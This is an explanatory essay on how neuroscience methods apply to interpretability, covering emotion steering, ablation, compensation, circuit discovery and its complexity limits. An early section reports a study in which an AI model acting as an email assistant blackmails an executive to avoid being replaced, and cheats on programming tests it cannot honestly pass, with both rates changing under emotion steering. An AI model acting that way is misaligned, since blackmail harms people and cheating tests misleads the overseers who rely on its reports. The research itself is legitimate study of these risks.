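The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers recorded the residual stream while the model processed the stories, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get that emotion's direction. To remove patterns unrelated to emotion, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half the variance, and removed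 these from each direction.

The emotion directions responded to meaning as well as wording. In one test, the user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. Activation along these directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

To steer the model, they added a direction v to the residual stream h at chosen layers:

h′ = h + sLv

Here v has length 1, L is the typical length of h at that layer, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength reverses its direction.

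In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal ratings, the increase would raise the chance of the model choosing the steered one from 50% to about 77%, and the decrease would lower it to about 15%.

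Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to zero. Steering towards "calm" also lowered the rate to zero, and steering away from it raised the rate to 66%. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that the scenario was a test.

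The model also attempted programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the steering strength for "desperate" rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any visible emotion in its text, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed the cause.

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increase did not come from negative emotion in general or from just any disturbance. Steering weakly towards "angry" increased blackmail, but steering strongly reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. An experiment that tested only one strength could therefore have concluded either that anger increases blackmail or that it reduces it.

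Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional humans, and say that these do not imply subjective experience. The directions responded to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant. They also seemed to track whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the results as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. This is the safer interpretation, since the directions came from stories about characters. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether the study can teach us anything about emotion in brains, but thinks it shows that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

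### What if another part can do the job?

Suppose components P and Q of a network each detect that a sentence is a question, and the network adds a question mark if either is active. Removing either component alone changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, yet removing both destroys the ability. If the network needed both components to be active, removing either one would destroy the ability.

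| Experiment | Either component is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate P during a question | Question mark stays | Question mark disappears |
| Ablate P and Q during a question | Question mark disappears | Question mark disappears |
| Patch P's question activity into a statement | Question mark appears | Nothing changes |
| Patch both into a statement | Question mark appears | Question mark appears |

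Ablating one component at a time misses backups, and patching one component at a time into a statement misses components that work only with a partner. Using both methods reveals both cases when there are two components, but with more components the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

Hu and colleagues describe a comparable experiment in mice by Li and others (2016). While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When Li's team briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. They concluded that either side can maintain the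 plan and help restore it in the other.

### Recovery in birds and networks

Brains can also change after damage, so the result of a lesion depends on when researchers test the animal. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied a brain area called Nif in zebra finches, which learn their courtship songs. Suddenly silencing Nif severely disrupted the song, but after permanent lesions of Nif, the song recovered without further intervention. The researchers found the same contrast in the motor cortex of rats performing a learned skill.

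The birds' recovery suggests that Nif is not indispensable for the song. Otchy and colleagues traced the disruption to HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and helps control song. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, but after a lesion of Nif, that activity returned to normal within days. Suppose an HVC neuron needs a total input of 7 to fire, and receives a song signal of 3 on top of a steady input of 5 from Nif. Without Nif, it receives only the song signal of 3 and stops firing. If the neuron then becomes more sensitive and needs an input of only 2, the song signal makes it fire at the right moments again. The sudden silencing would have made Nif look like a source of the song, when Nif only provided the steady input that HVC needed to work normally.

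Other experiments on HVC also show that results can depend on when the birds are tested. *The Song Must Go On* reports that cutting HVC in two on both sides of the brain left the song largely intact in five finches, and that the remaining distortions disappeared within days. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song was almost unchanged for the first day or two, bore no resemblance to the original by day 10, and later recovered. A single test could have made these neurons seem either essential or irrelevant, depending on the day.

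An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it can't recover over several days in this way. But damage to one layer changes the input to later layers, which can compensate within a single forward pass. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs.

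Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. When a researcher ablates the first head, the later one adds 3.5 instead of 1. The score falls from 5 to 3.5, so the first head seems to contribute only 1.5. If the researcher holds the later head at its original activation during the ablation, the score falls from 5 to 1, which shows that the first head's direct contribution is 4. Nobody can yet freeze the rest of an animal's brain like this, so compensation is easier to measure in networks.

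Suddenly silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, whereas compensation makes the attention head look less important than it is. Researchers therefore can't correct for these side effects by assuming that interventions always bias results in the same direction.

### Success in the wrong place

An intervention can also change the output through a part that has no role in producing the original answer. In a hypothetical layer, unit 1 is 1 for the France prompt and −1 for the Italy prompt, but it has no connection to anything later. Unit 2 connects to the output but is 0 for both prompts. The information that determines the answer takes another route, which gives "Paris" an advantage of 0.5 for France and −0.5 for Italy. Any activity in unit 2 would be added to this advantage.

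Now suppose a researcher searches for the direction in this layer that has the strongest effect, and finds one that combines the two units equally. Position along this direction depends on the sum of their activations, which is 1 for France and −1 for Italy. Patching the France value into the Italy run raises the sum to 1 without changing the difference between the units:

(−1, 0) becomes (0, 1)

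The patch activates unit 2 for the first time, which raises the advantage of "Paris" from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the answer. The researcher may conclude that this direction carries the country's identity to the output, but nothing in the layer does so in normal use. The patch combined a unit that distinguishes the countries but doesn't affect the output with unit 2, which can affect the output but is normally inactive.

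The researcher can catch this mistake by patching both units completely. The activations then become (1, 0), unit 2 stays inactive, and the answer remains "Rome". When replacing a whole layer has no effect but replacing part of it does, the partial patch has probably created activity that the network doesn't normally use.

Permanent edits can mislead researchers in a simpler way. The residual stream is a running sum, so a later block can outweigh an earlier one. If block 5 gives "Paris" an advantage of 3 over "Rome", an engineer can make the model answer "Rome" by editing block 20 to subtract 6 from that advantage. The edit shows that block 20 can control the answer, but the fact still came from block 5. This may be one reason researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a fact by editing a part other than the one that seems to store it.

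### From an effect to a role

Even when an intervention affects the right part, its effect can be consistent with several explanations of what that part does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting what else should change if that explanation is true. Suppose ablating a component stops a model from naming the capital of France. The component might recognise France, look up capitals, or pass every kind of answer to the output. Three further questions distinguish these roles.

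| Possible role | Capital of France | Capital of Italy | Currency of France | Currency of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises France | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Looks up capitals | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Passes on every answer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

By this standard, the language-network study established a large effect but not the role of the selected units. They might handle grammar, or they might carry something that every task posed in words requires. Performance fell much more on judgements of grammatical acceptability and sentiment than on some tests of inference, but this narrows down the role only slightly.

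In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues increased the model's blackmail rate in two ways that seemed to work differently. When they steered it towards "desperate", its reasoning became frantic and focused on its own survival. When they steered it away from "nervous", it reasoned calmly and expressed few moral reservations. The researchers could not tell from the blackmail rate alone whether steering had added urgency or removed restraint.

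## Can the methods find the true mechanism, and at what cost?

When several explanations fit an experiment, a neuroscientist can't look up the right one, because nobody has the design of a brain. Engineers do have the design of a radio, and in 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could repair one using their own field's methods. He imagined them collecting many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them from close range, and noting which damaged component went with which fault. Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They ran the standard analyses of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which is more complex than a radio, to see how much of its known design they would recover.

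### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its wiring and 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as a neuroscientist would treat an animal's behaviours.

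Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm developed for maps of the brain sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of these types made sense, such as one that stores a digital state and one that controls the flow of data to and from the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show how the chip computes anything. Still, the simulation could not have run without the wiring map.

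The researchers then lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. All the games failed in 1,560 cases, two failed in 200, and only one failed in 186. The other lesions had no effect. The 186 transistors help to carry out simple operations such as addition, and presumably one game needed a particular operation while starting up and the others did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. The rules of Donkey Kong are also not stored in the chip, which reads them from memory one instruction at a time.

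To draw tuning curves, the researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five examples in the paper directly sets the pixel's brightness, and the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. For example, a transistor that switches on often while a bright title screen loads will seem tuned to brightness, whatever its function.

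Correlations were no more helpful. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had almost unrelated activity, but a model that treated all 64 as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. This can happen in very simple systems. Suppose someone tosses two coins, then sets a third to heads if they match and tails if they don't. Any two of the three coins look independent, although together they determine the third. Recordings from real neurons also show weak pairwise and strong overall correlation. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact, but on the chip very simple interactions produced it.

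The researchers also averaged the switching within regions, much as a brain scan averages over many neurons. The regions had distinct rhythms that resembled those of brains, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers then used Granger causality to test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. The test correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

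Finally, the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. One component followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. In an animal, neuroscientists would usually take such matches as evidence that they had found variables the brain uses. The matches in the chip were real, but the researchers learned little from them about how it processes information. The comparison also covered 150 pairs, which gave many chances to find a good match. The researchers had chosen six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

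### Was the test fair?

Jonas and Kording raise the main objections themselves. A small team designed the processor over a few years, whereas evolution and learning shaped the brain. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and a damaged brain can reorganise. They therefore warn against generalising from processors to brains. But many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it is small and deterministic and allows any experiment. A method that fails on the chip would succeed on a brain only if some property of the brain helped it. Brain areas might be more specialised than parts of a chip, for example, but Jonas and Kording suspect that this specialisation is partly an illusion.

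A second objection is that three games are a poor set of behaviours, because starting any game uses many of the chip's functions at once. The lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Jonas and Kording accept this but reply that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention and several senses. Their reply defends the comparison with brains but is less relevant to language models, because an interpretability researcher can write thousands of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a capital or a currency.

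The researchers also did not try every method. They used the classic ones that graduate students learn, and they describe their use of them as naïve. They damaged transistors only one at a time and did not patch activity from one run into another. They also did not start from a theory of what the chip was doing. They write that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. The study is therefore strong evidence against collecting data in the hope that structure in the data will explain the system, but much weaker evidence against using an intervention to test a specific hypothesis.

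### Testing the tools on networks

In 2022, Lindsay proposed artificial networks as a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip, because they offer the same complete access but resemble brains more closely. With that access, researchers who can't explain a network's behaviour can't blame an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay also distinguishes a method's mathematical soundness from its usefulness, since a sound method can find interesting patterns without helping anyone understand the system. If researchers seldom publish analyses that led nowhere, the familiar tools will also look better than they are.

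Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay prefers systems whose mechanism nobody knows. Someone who knows that a chip contains adders may see one in results that would mean nothing to other people. Hand-built test systems also tend to have the tidy mechanisms that people already expect. She would test an explanation by experiment, as in her example of the noisy digits. This is a good test of what an explanation includes, but it may not reveal what the explanation omits. To find omissions, researchers need at least some systems whose mechanism is already known.

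The early results are mixed. Lindsay cites the experiments in which highly selective units proved less important than physiologists had assumed, and suggests that the focus on single cells partly reflects the limits of older recording equipment. She also describes a 2019 study of recurrent networks by Maheswaranathan and others, separate from their work on restaurant reviews. Representational similarity analysis detected differences between the networks that were unrelated to their function, while certain features of the dynamics indicated the computation more consistently.

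In other tests, researchers build in the answer beforehand. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with artificial data, and sparse autoencoders recovered most of the known features. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow two rules. One cue signalled that the network should copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the trained networks, and an automated circuit search then detected the difference in all six. Because the researchers used ablation to establish the correct answer, this test compared one method with another, not with a mechanism known in advance.

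An untrained network provides the opposite check. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing, so a method that reports a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. Automated scores for explanations of sparse autoencoder features failed this check in GPT-2, while counts of effective dimensions clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones.

### When several explanations fit

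A method can pass these checks and still return only one of many correct answers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It has six parts:

| Part | Its output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | 1 each if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
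| 6 | Always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts equal 1. Parts 2 and 3 always match, as do parts 4 and 5, so each pair cancels out. The output therefore always equals x₂.

A researcher now looks for a circuit, meaning a set of parts that gives the same output when the rest are silent. Part 1 is a circuit by itself, and parts 2 and 4 together form another. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, parts 2 and 4 are both at 1 and the output is 0, as it should be. If both inputs are 1, only part 2 is at 1 and the output is 1. Part 3 can replace part 2, and part 5 can replace part 4, so there are five circuits that have no superfluous parts. These use two algorithms. Part 1 copies x₂, while each pair computes x₂ by combining x₁ with a comparison of the inputs. Including circuits with superfluous parts, 16 of the 64 possible subsets reproduce the output perfectly.

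Single lesions don't identify the true mechanism. Silencing any one of the first five parts breaks the intact network, even though part 1 can do the task alone. Testing different inputs doesn't help either, because the two algorithms give the same output for all four possible inputs. All five parts affect the intact network's output, so it may be a mistake to look for one true circuit among them.

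Trained networks have the same problem. As Bayat Makou and colleagues recount, Méloux and others (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit and then interpret it, and the other was to propose an algorithm and then look for the parts that carry it out. Neither strategy singled out one explanation, because a network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match a network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

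This ambiguity does less harm when two circuits run the same algorithm in different places, because a researcher can still predict what the network will do. Two different algorithms that give the same outputs on every input tested so far are a bigger problem, because they may differ on the next one.

### Many circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the problem in language models. In their main task, copying, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must supply the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four.

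The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an automated search that tests the connections between a network's components one by one. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's prediction barely changes, the search discards the connection. The researchers ran the search three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct connections in the pair.

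| Model | Connections in the network | Share kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

An overlap of 0.385 means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 56, so repeating the search on new words of the same frequency changed much of the circuit. Changing the frequency altered it slightly more in every model. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that language models have a special mechanism for rare words.

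Further tests, however, suggested that the circuits were not specialised by band. When the researchers added the connections found only in one band's circuits to those common to all five conditions, performance on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on that band, depending on the model. Only 1% to 2% of these supposedly specialised connections were stable across repeated runs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the computation.

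Redundancy explains how one computation can yield so many circuits. If either of two connections can do a job, the search may discard the first one it tests and then have to keep the other. A tiny difference in the data can change which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

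They also found a flaw in how researchers usually test circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those the search rejected. This made circuits seem as much as 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with the selected connections alone.

The algorithm was much more stable than the list of connections. In the standard account of copying, one attention head marks each token with the token that came before it, and a later head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lay in the core common to all conditions. This is encouraging for explanations at Marr's algorithmic level, although copying is a simple task and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The differences between circuits can also be real. The same paper cites Mahaut and Franzon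 (2025), who found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

### What the proofs rule out

One way to find the smallest circuit in a network of 40 parts is to test every subset. There are about 1.1 trillion subsets, so at 1,000 tests per second this would take 35 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 13 days, but adding ten more parts would bring the time back to 35 years. A clever search might skip most of the subsets, and theorists can ask whether any search does so for every network.

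Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many questions about circuits the answer is no, given an assumption that most computer scientists accept (that P and NP, two classes of problem, are different). They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of simple units like those in a transformer's feed-forward layers. One of their questions reads:

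Given a network M, an input x and a limit u, find a circuit C of at most u units such that C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

Many variants of this question are NP-hard, so no known method can answer every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. If the time grew as the square of the size, doubling a network from 40 parts to 80 would make the search take four times as long, whereas trying every subset of parts would take about a trillion times as long.

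The local question above concerns one input, and a single run is enough to check a proposed answer. A global version requires a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Even checking an answer is then hard, because an input made of just 100 yes-or-no values can take about 10³⁰ forms. Adolfi and colleagues prove that local and global questions differ in difficulty. They think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on the tested inputs often fail on others.

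The proofs show that many circuit questions stay hard even when one feature of the network, such as its number of layers, is small. Some other hard problems become manageable under that condition. For example, if the time needed to solve a problem grew as 2 to the power of the number of layers, multiplied by the number of units, ten layers would multiply the work by only 1,024.

Adolfi and colleagues found that many of these questions can't be answered in a reasonable time, even approximately, by any of the four kinds of method they considered. The first finds a circuit at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest. The second can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size if given more time. The third may fail on a few cases, and the fourth has only a high probability of success. These results don't by themselves rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most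 twice the smallest size.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports a similar difficulty in abstract models of biological circuits. Finding the circuit remained hard even with many other obstacles assumed away, and approximation did not help. This supports the premise that brains and artificial networks pose the same kind of problem, but it also means that better recordings would not solve that problem.

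### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that any fast method will fail on some networks, but these may be contrived ones that training would never produce. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies routinely plan good routes because real road maps are not the worst case. Training might likewise give networks a structure that a search could exploit.

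Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say what structure might make the search easier. They also argue that the problem seems hard in practice, because existing search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That argument is weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Researchers still don't know whether circuit search is hard for ordinary trained networks.

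Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit, and one with a few superfluous parts may be just as easy to understand. The proofs mainly weaken claims that a search has found the minimal circuit, or that an automated method will always find it in networks of any size. They are less of a problem for a researcher who proposes a circuit based on something other than a search, such as a theory of the task, because testing one proposal on chosen inputs takes only a few runs.

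### Weaker guarantees and cheaper searches

Some useful questions are easy to answer. For example, Adolfi and colleagues showed that a fast search can find a circuit with at least one essential part. Hadad and colleagues rank this guarantee lowest of four. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of checks a straightforward search would need for 40 parts.

| Guarantee | Example from the six-part network | Checks |
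|---|---|---|
| At least one part is indispensable | Parts 1 to 5 | 6 |
| No single part can go | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | 820 |
| No group of parts can go | Parts 2 and 4 | 1.1 trillion |
| No smaller circuit exists | Part 1 | 1.1 trillion |

Each of the six checks halves the range left to search. The researcher numbers the parts and silences 1 to 20. If the network still works, she silences 1 to 30, and if it fails, she silences only 1 to 10. After six checks she has a working circuit that breaks when she removes one particular part. She doesn't know whether the circuit needs its other parts, and many of them may be superfluous.

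For the next guarantee, she tries removing each part in turn and repeats this until a pass removes nothing. This takes at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 checks. The remaining circuit can still contain a group of parts that could be removed together. In the circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3, removing any one part spoils the output, but removing parts 2 and 3 together does not.

That trap exists because adding a part can break a working circuit. Part 1 works alone but not together with part 2. If adding parts never broke a working circuit, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, the 820 checks would also be enough for the third guarantee. Whenever a group of parts could be removed, the researcher could put back all but one and the circuit would still work, so she would already have found a single part to remove. Hadad and colleagues use monotonicity to determine when a simple search can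 provide the stronger guarantees.

They also strengthen the checks. Researchers normally compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software, which calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. For a unit with weights of 2 and −0.5, if the first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, the weighted sum must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The software carries such limits through the network and the circuit side by side, and can then prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. The proof can also cover every value that the silenced parts could take on a range of inputs. In tests on image networks, tiny changes were enough to make circuits found by ordinary sampling disagree with the network. The proofs take a lot of computation, and Hadad and colleagues did not attempt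 them on language models.

Other researchers have tried to make the search cheaper. ACDC has to test the 80,581 connections of Pythia 1.4B one by one, and the extraction work in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues took about 736 hours of processing on graphics chips. Attribution methods instead estimate the effects of all the connections at once, from the slope of the output with respect to each activation:

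estimated effect = change in activation × slope

The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes. If a unit's sum is −1, its activation and slope are both zero, so the estimated effect of raising the sum by 3 is zero, but the activation would actually rise to 2. In the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by one attribution method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Ranking connections separately can leave a set that doesn't form a working path. Which method works best may depend on the task, though, because a version of the same attribution method had the best average score on a public benchmark.

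ACC++, a 2026 method by Franco and others, is designed to trace the flow of information in a single run, without patching. That makes it practical to find a separate circuit for each prompt. When Franco's group did this for a task where a model must work out which of two people receives something, the circuits fell into families that matched the wording of the prompts.

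## Which differences between brains and networks make borrowed methods misleading?

Neuroscientists developed their methods for living tissue, and many of those methods rely on facts about brains that usually go unstated because they are so familiar. For example, neighbouring neurons tend to do related things, and a neuron sends pulses rather than a single number. If such a fact is untrue of an artificial network, the method will usually still produce a result, which may look normal. The table lists the main differences.

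| In a network | Method that assumes otherwise | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read every activation and weight | Estimating connections from recorded activity | Missing a connection that the weights would reveal |
| The order of units in a layer is arbitrary | Mapping functions to regions | Treating neighbouring units as an area with a function |
| The residual stream has no built-in axes | Recording from single units | Reading meaning into a side effect of training |
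| Activations can be negative and have no timing | Measures based on firing rates and spikes | Scores that make no sense |
| A model can look up earlier text | Searching for memory as sustained activity | Concluding that the model has forgotten |
| The training data are human writing | Naming activity after psychological states | Mistaking knowledge of a state for the state itself |

### Does full access make the old methods obsolete?

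In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists six advantages he has over neuroscientists. He can record how every unit responds to millions of images, without noise or synaptic fatigue. He can also read the weights, whereas a neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram would still not know how strong each connection was, or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Image networks repeat the same unit at every position in the image, so he only needs to study one copy. By his count, the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1, even broadly defined, has about 1,000 distinct units.

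The fourth advantage is activation maximisation, in which a computer constructs an input that excites a unit. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an eye or a patch of fur, which appear together in photographs. If the computer starts from random noise and produces only an eye, the unit probably responds to eyes. Neuroscientists have tried this by training a network to imitate a neuron and then constructing images that excite the network. Olah notes that such images may contain details that excite the network but not the neuron.

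The last two entries are exact edits and identical copies. Cammarata and others rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into the original. Hilton and others blinded a game-playing network to one particular enemy without harming its other skills. Every laboratory can study an identical copy of InceptionV1, so Olah's collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 detects cars. By contrast, a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron will soon lose access to it, and nobody else can record from it.

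Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, so they have little use for some neuroscience methods. Barrett and colleagues list techniques that neuroscientists developed to cope with missing data, combine separate recordings and allow for noise in spikes. Granger causality is also of little use, because it estimates influences from activity, and interpretability researchers can test those influences directly. When researchers applied it to a microprocessor, it missed a real influence.

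Other methods work better on networks than on brains. Suppose a neuron's response to one picture varies with a standard deviation of 8 spikes per second. A physiologist needs 64 showings to reduce the uncertainty of the average to 1 spike per second, because 8 ÷ √64 = 1. An interpretability researcher needs only one showing per picture, so can use 64 different pictures and get a much fuller tuning curve. Decoding, similarity analysis and ablation all benefit in this way. These methods are still necessary, because knowing every number in a network leaves questions open, such as what information a layer contains and whether the network uses it.

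### Which advantages shrink in large models?

Olah wrote his list with image networks in mind, and some of it applies less well to large transformers. A transformer reuses its weights for every token, so researchers don't have to study each position in a text separately. But it doesn't repeat units within a layer as an image network does, so researchers get no equivalent of the reduction from 150 million to 1,000. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 units at its block outputs alone.

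Recording everything also takes a lot of storage. If each of those activations takes two bytes, one token produces about 262 kilobytes of data and a million tokens produce 262 gigabytes, not counting the units inside the feed-forward layers. In a mixture of experts, a unit has no activation for tokens that go to other experts. If a model sends each token through four of 128 experts, an expert with an even share processes about 3% of tokens. Collecting 1,000 readings from one of its units would take about 32,000 tokens, and recording the missing readings as zeros would distort the tuning curve.

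Constructing inputs is harder for text than for images. A computer can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the unit responds more, but it can't change the token "cat" slightly towards "dog". With text, it has to try whole tokens or optimise an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

Outsiders lose most of the advantages on Olah's list when a company keeps a model's weights private. He and colleagues mention models that researchers can reach only through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Anthropic's own staff could steer Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a university laboratory can't repeat the experiment on that model. It can try a similar experiment on an open model, much as a physiologist repeats a finding in another animal, but a different result might come from a difference between the models rather than a mistake in the original study. Unlike a physiologist,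 who can insert an electrode, the laboratory can't record activity inside the private model. Methods that need only behaviour, such as psychophysics, therefore matter more for private models than Olah's list suggests.

### Does a unit's position mean anything?

A long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so brains benefit from having neurons that communicate often close together. A forum post, *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, similarly argues that the brain's metabolism favours keeping computations concentrated in space and time. Brain scanning depends on this clustering. If the neurons for faces and houses were thoroughly mixed, every voxel would contain both and their signals would be hard to separate.

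A standard layer has no such pressure to keep connections short. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a connection between unit 1 and unit 9,000 takes no more computation than one between unit 1 and unit 2. Swapping two units in a layer along with all their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so ten units can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders with the same result.

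To see the error that can follow, suppose a layer has four units. Units A and B are at 1 for sentences, and C and D are at 0. A researcher who averages neighbouring pairs, as a scanner averages nearby neurons, gets these results:

| Order of units | First pair | Second pair | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | Language sits on the left |
| A, C, B, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | Language is spread evenly |

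Both rows describe the same network, so neither conclusion is about how it works.

Localisation in a network therefore needs another justification, and the architecture sometimes provides one. Layers run in a fixed order, so "the model has this information by layer 10" is meaningful. Each attention head has its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it uses, so it is a reasonable unit to ablate. In an image network, position within an activation map corresponds to position in the picture. Elsewhere researchers have to group units by what they do, as the language-network study did when it ranked units by their responses and ignored their location. Calling such a group a "network" can suggest that it has borders like an organ, but the ranking did not establish any.

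Engineers can also give position a meaning by adding a cost for long connections to the training objective. One simple version is

total cost = task error + λ × Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places the engineer has assigned to them, and λ sets how much distance matters. A weight of 0.5 adds 5λ to the cost across a distance of 10, but only 0.5λ across a distance of 1. Training can then lower the cost by keeping strong connections short. Jascha Achterberg, a co-author of the paper by He and colleagues, published work on spatially embedded recurrent networks with others in 2023.

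Networks trained with a distance penalty show that artificial networks can have spatial structure, but they don't justify using spatial methods on models trained without one. A cluster in a network trained with the penalty is not evidence of where functions lie in Llama 3, which was trained without it.

### Are single units special?

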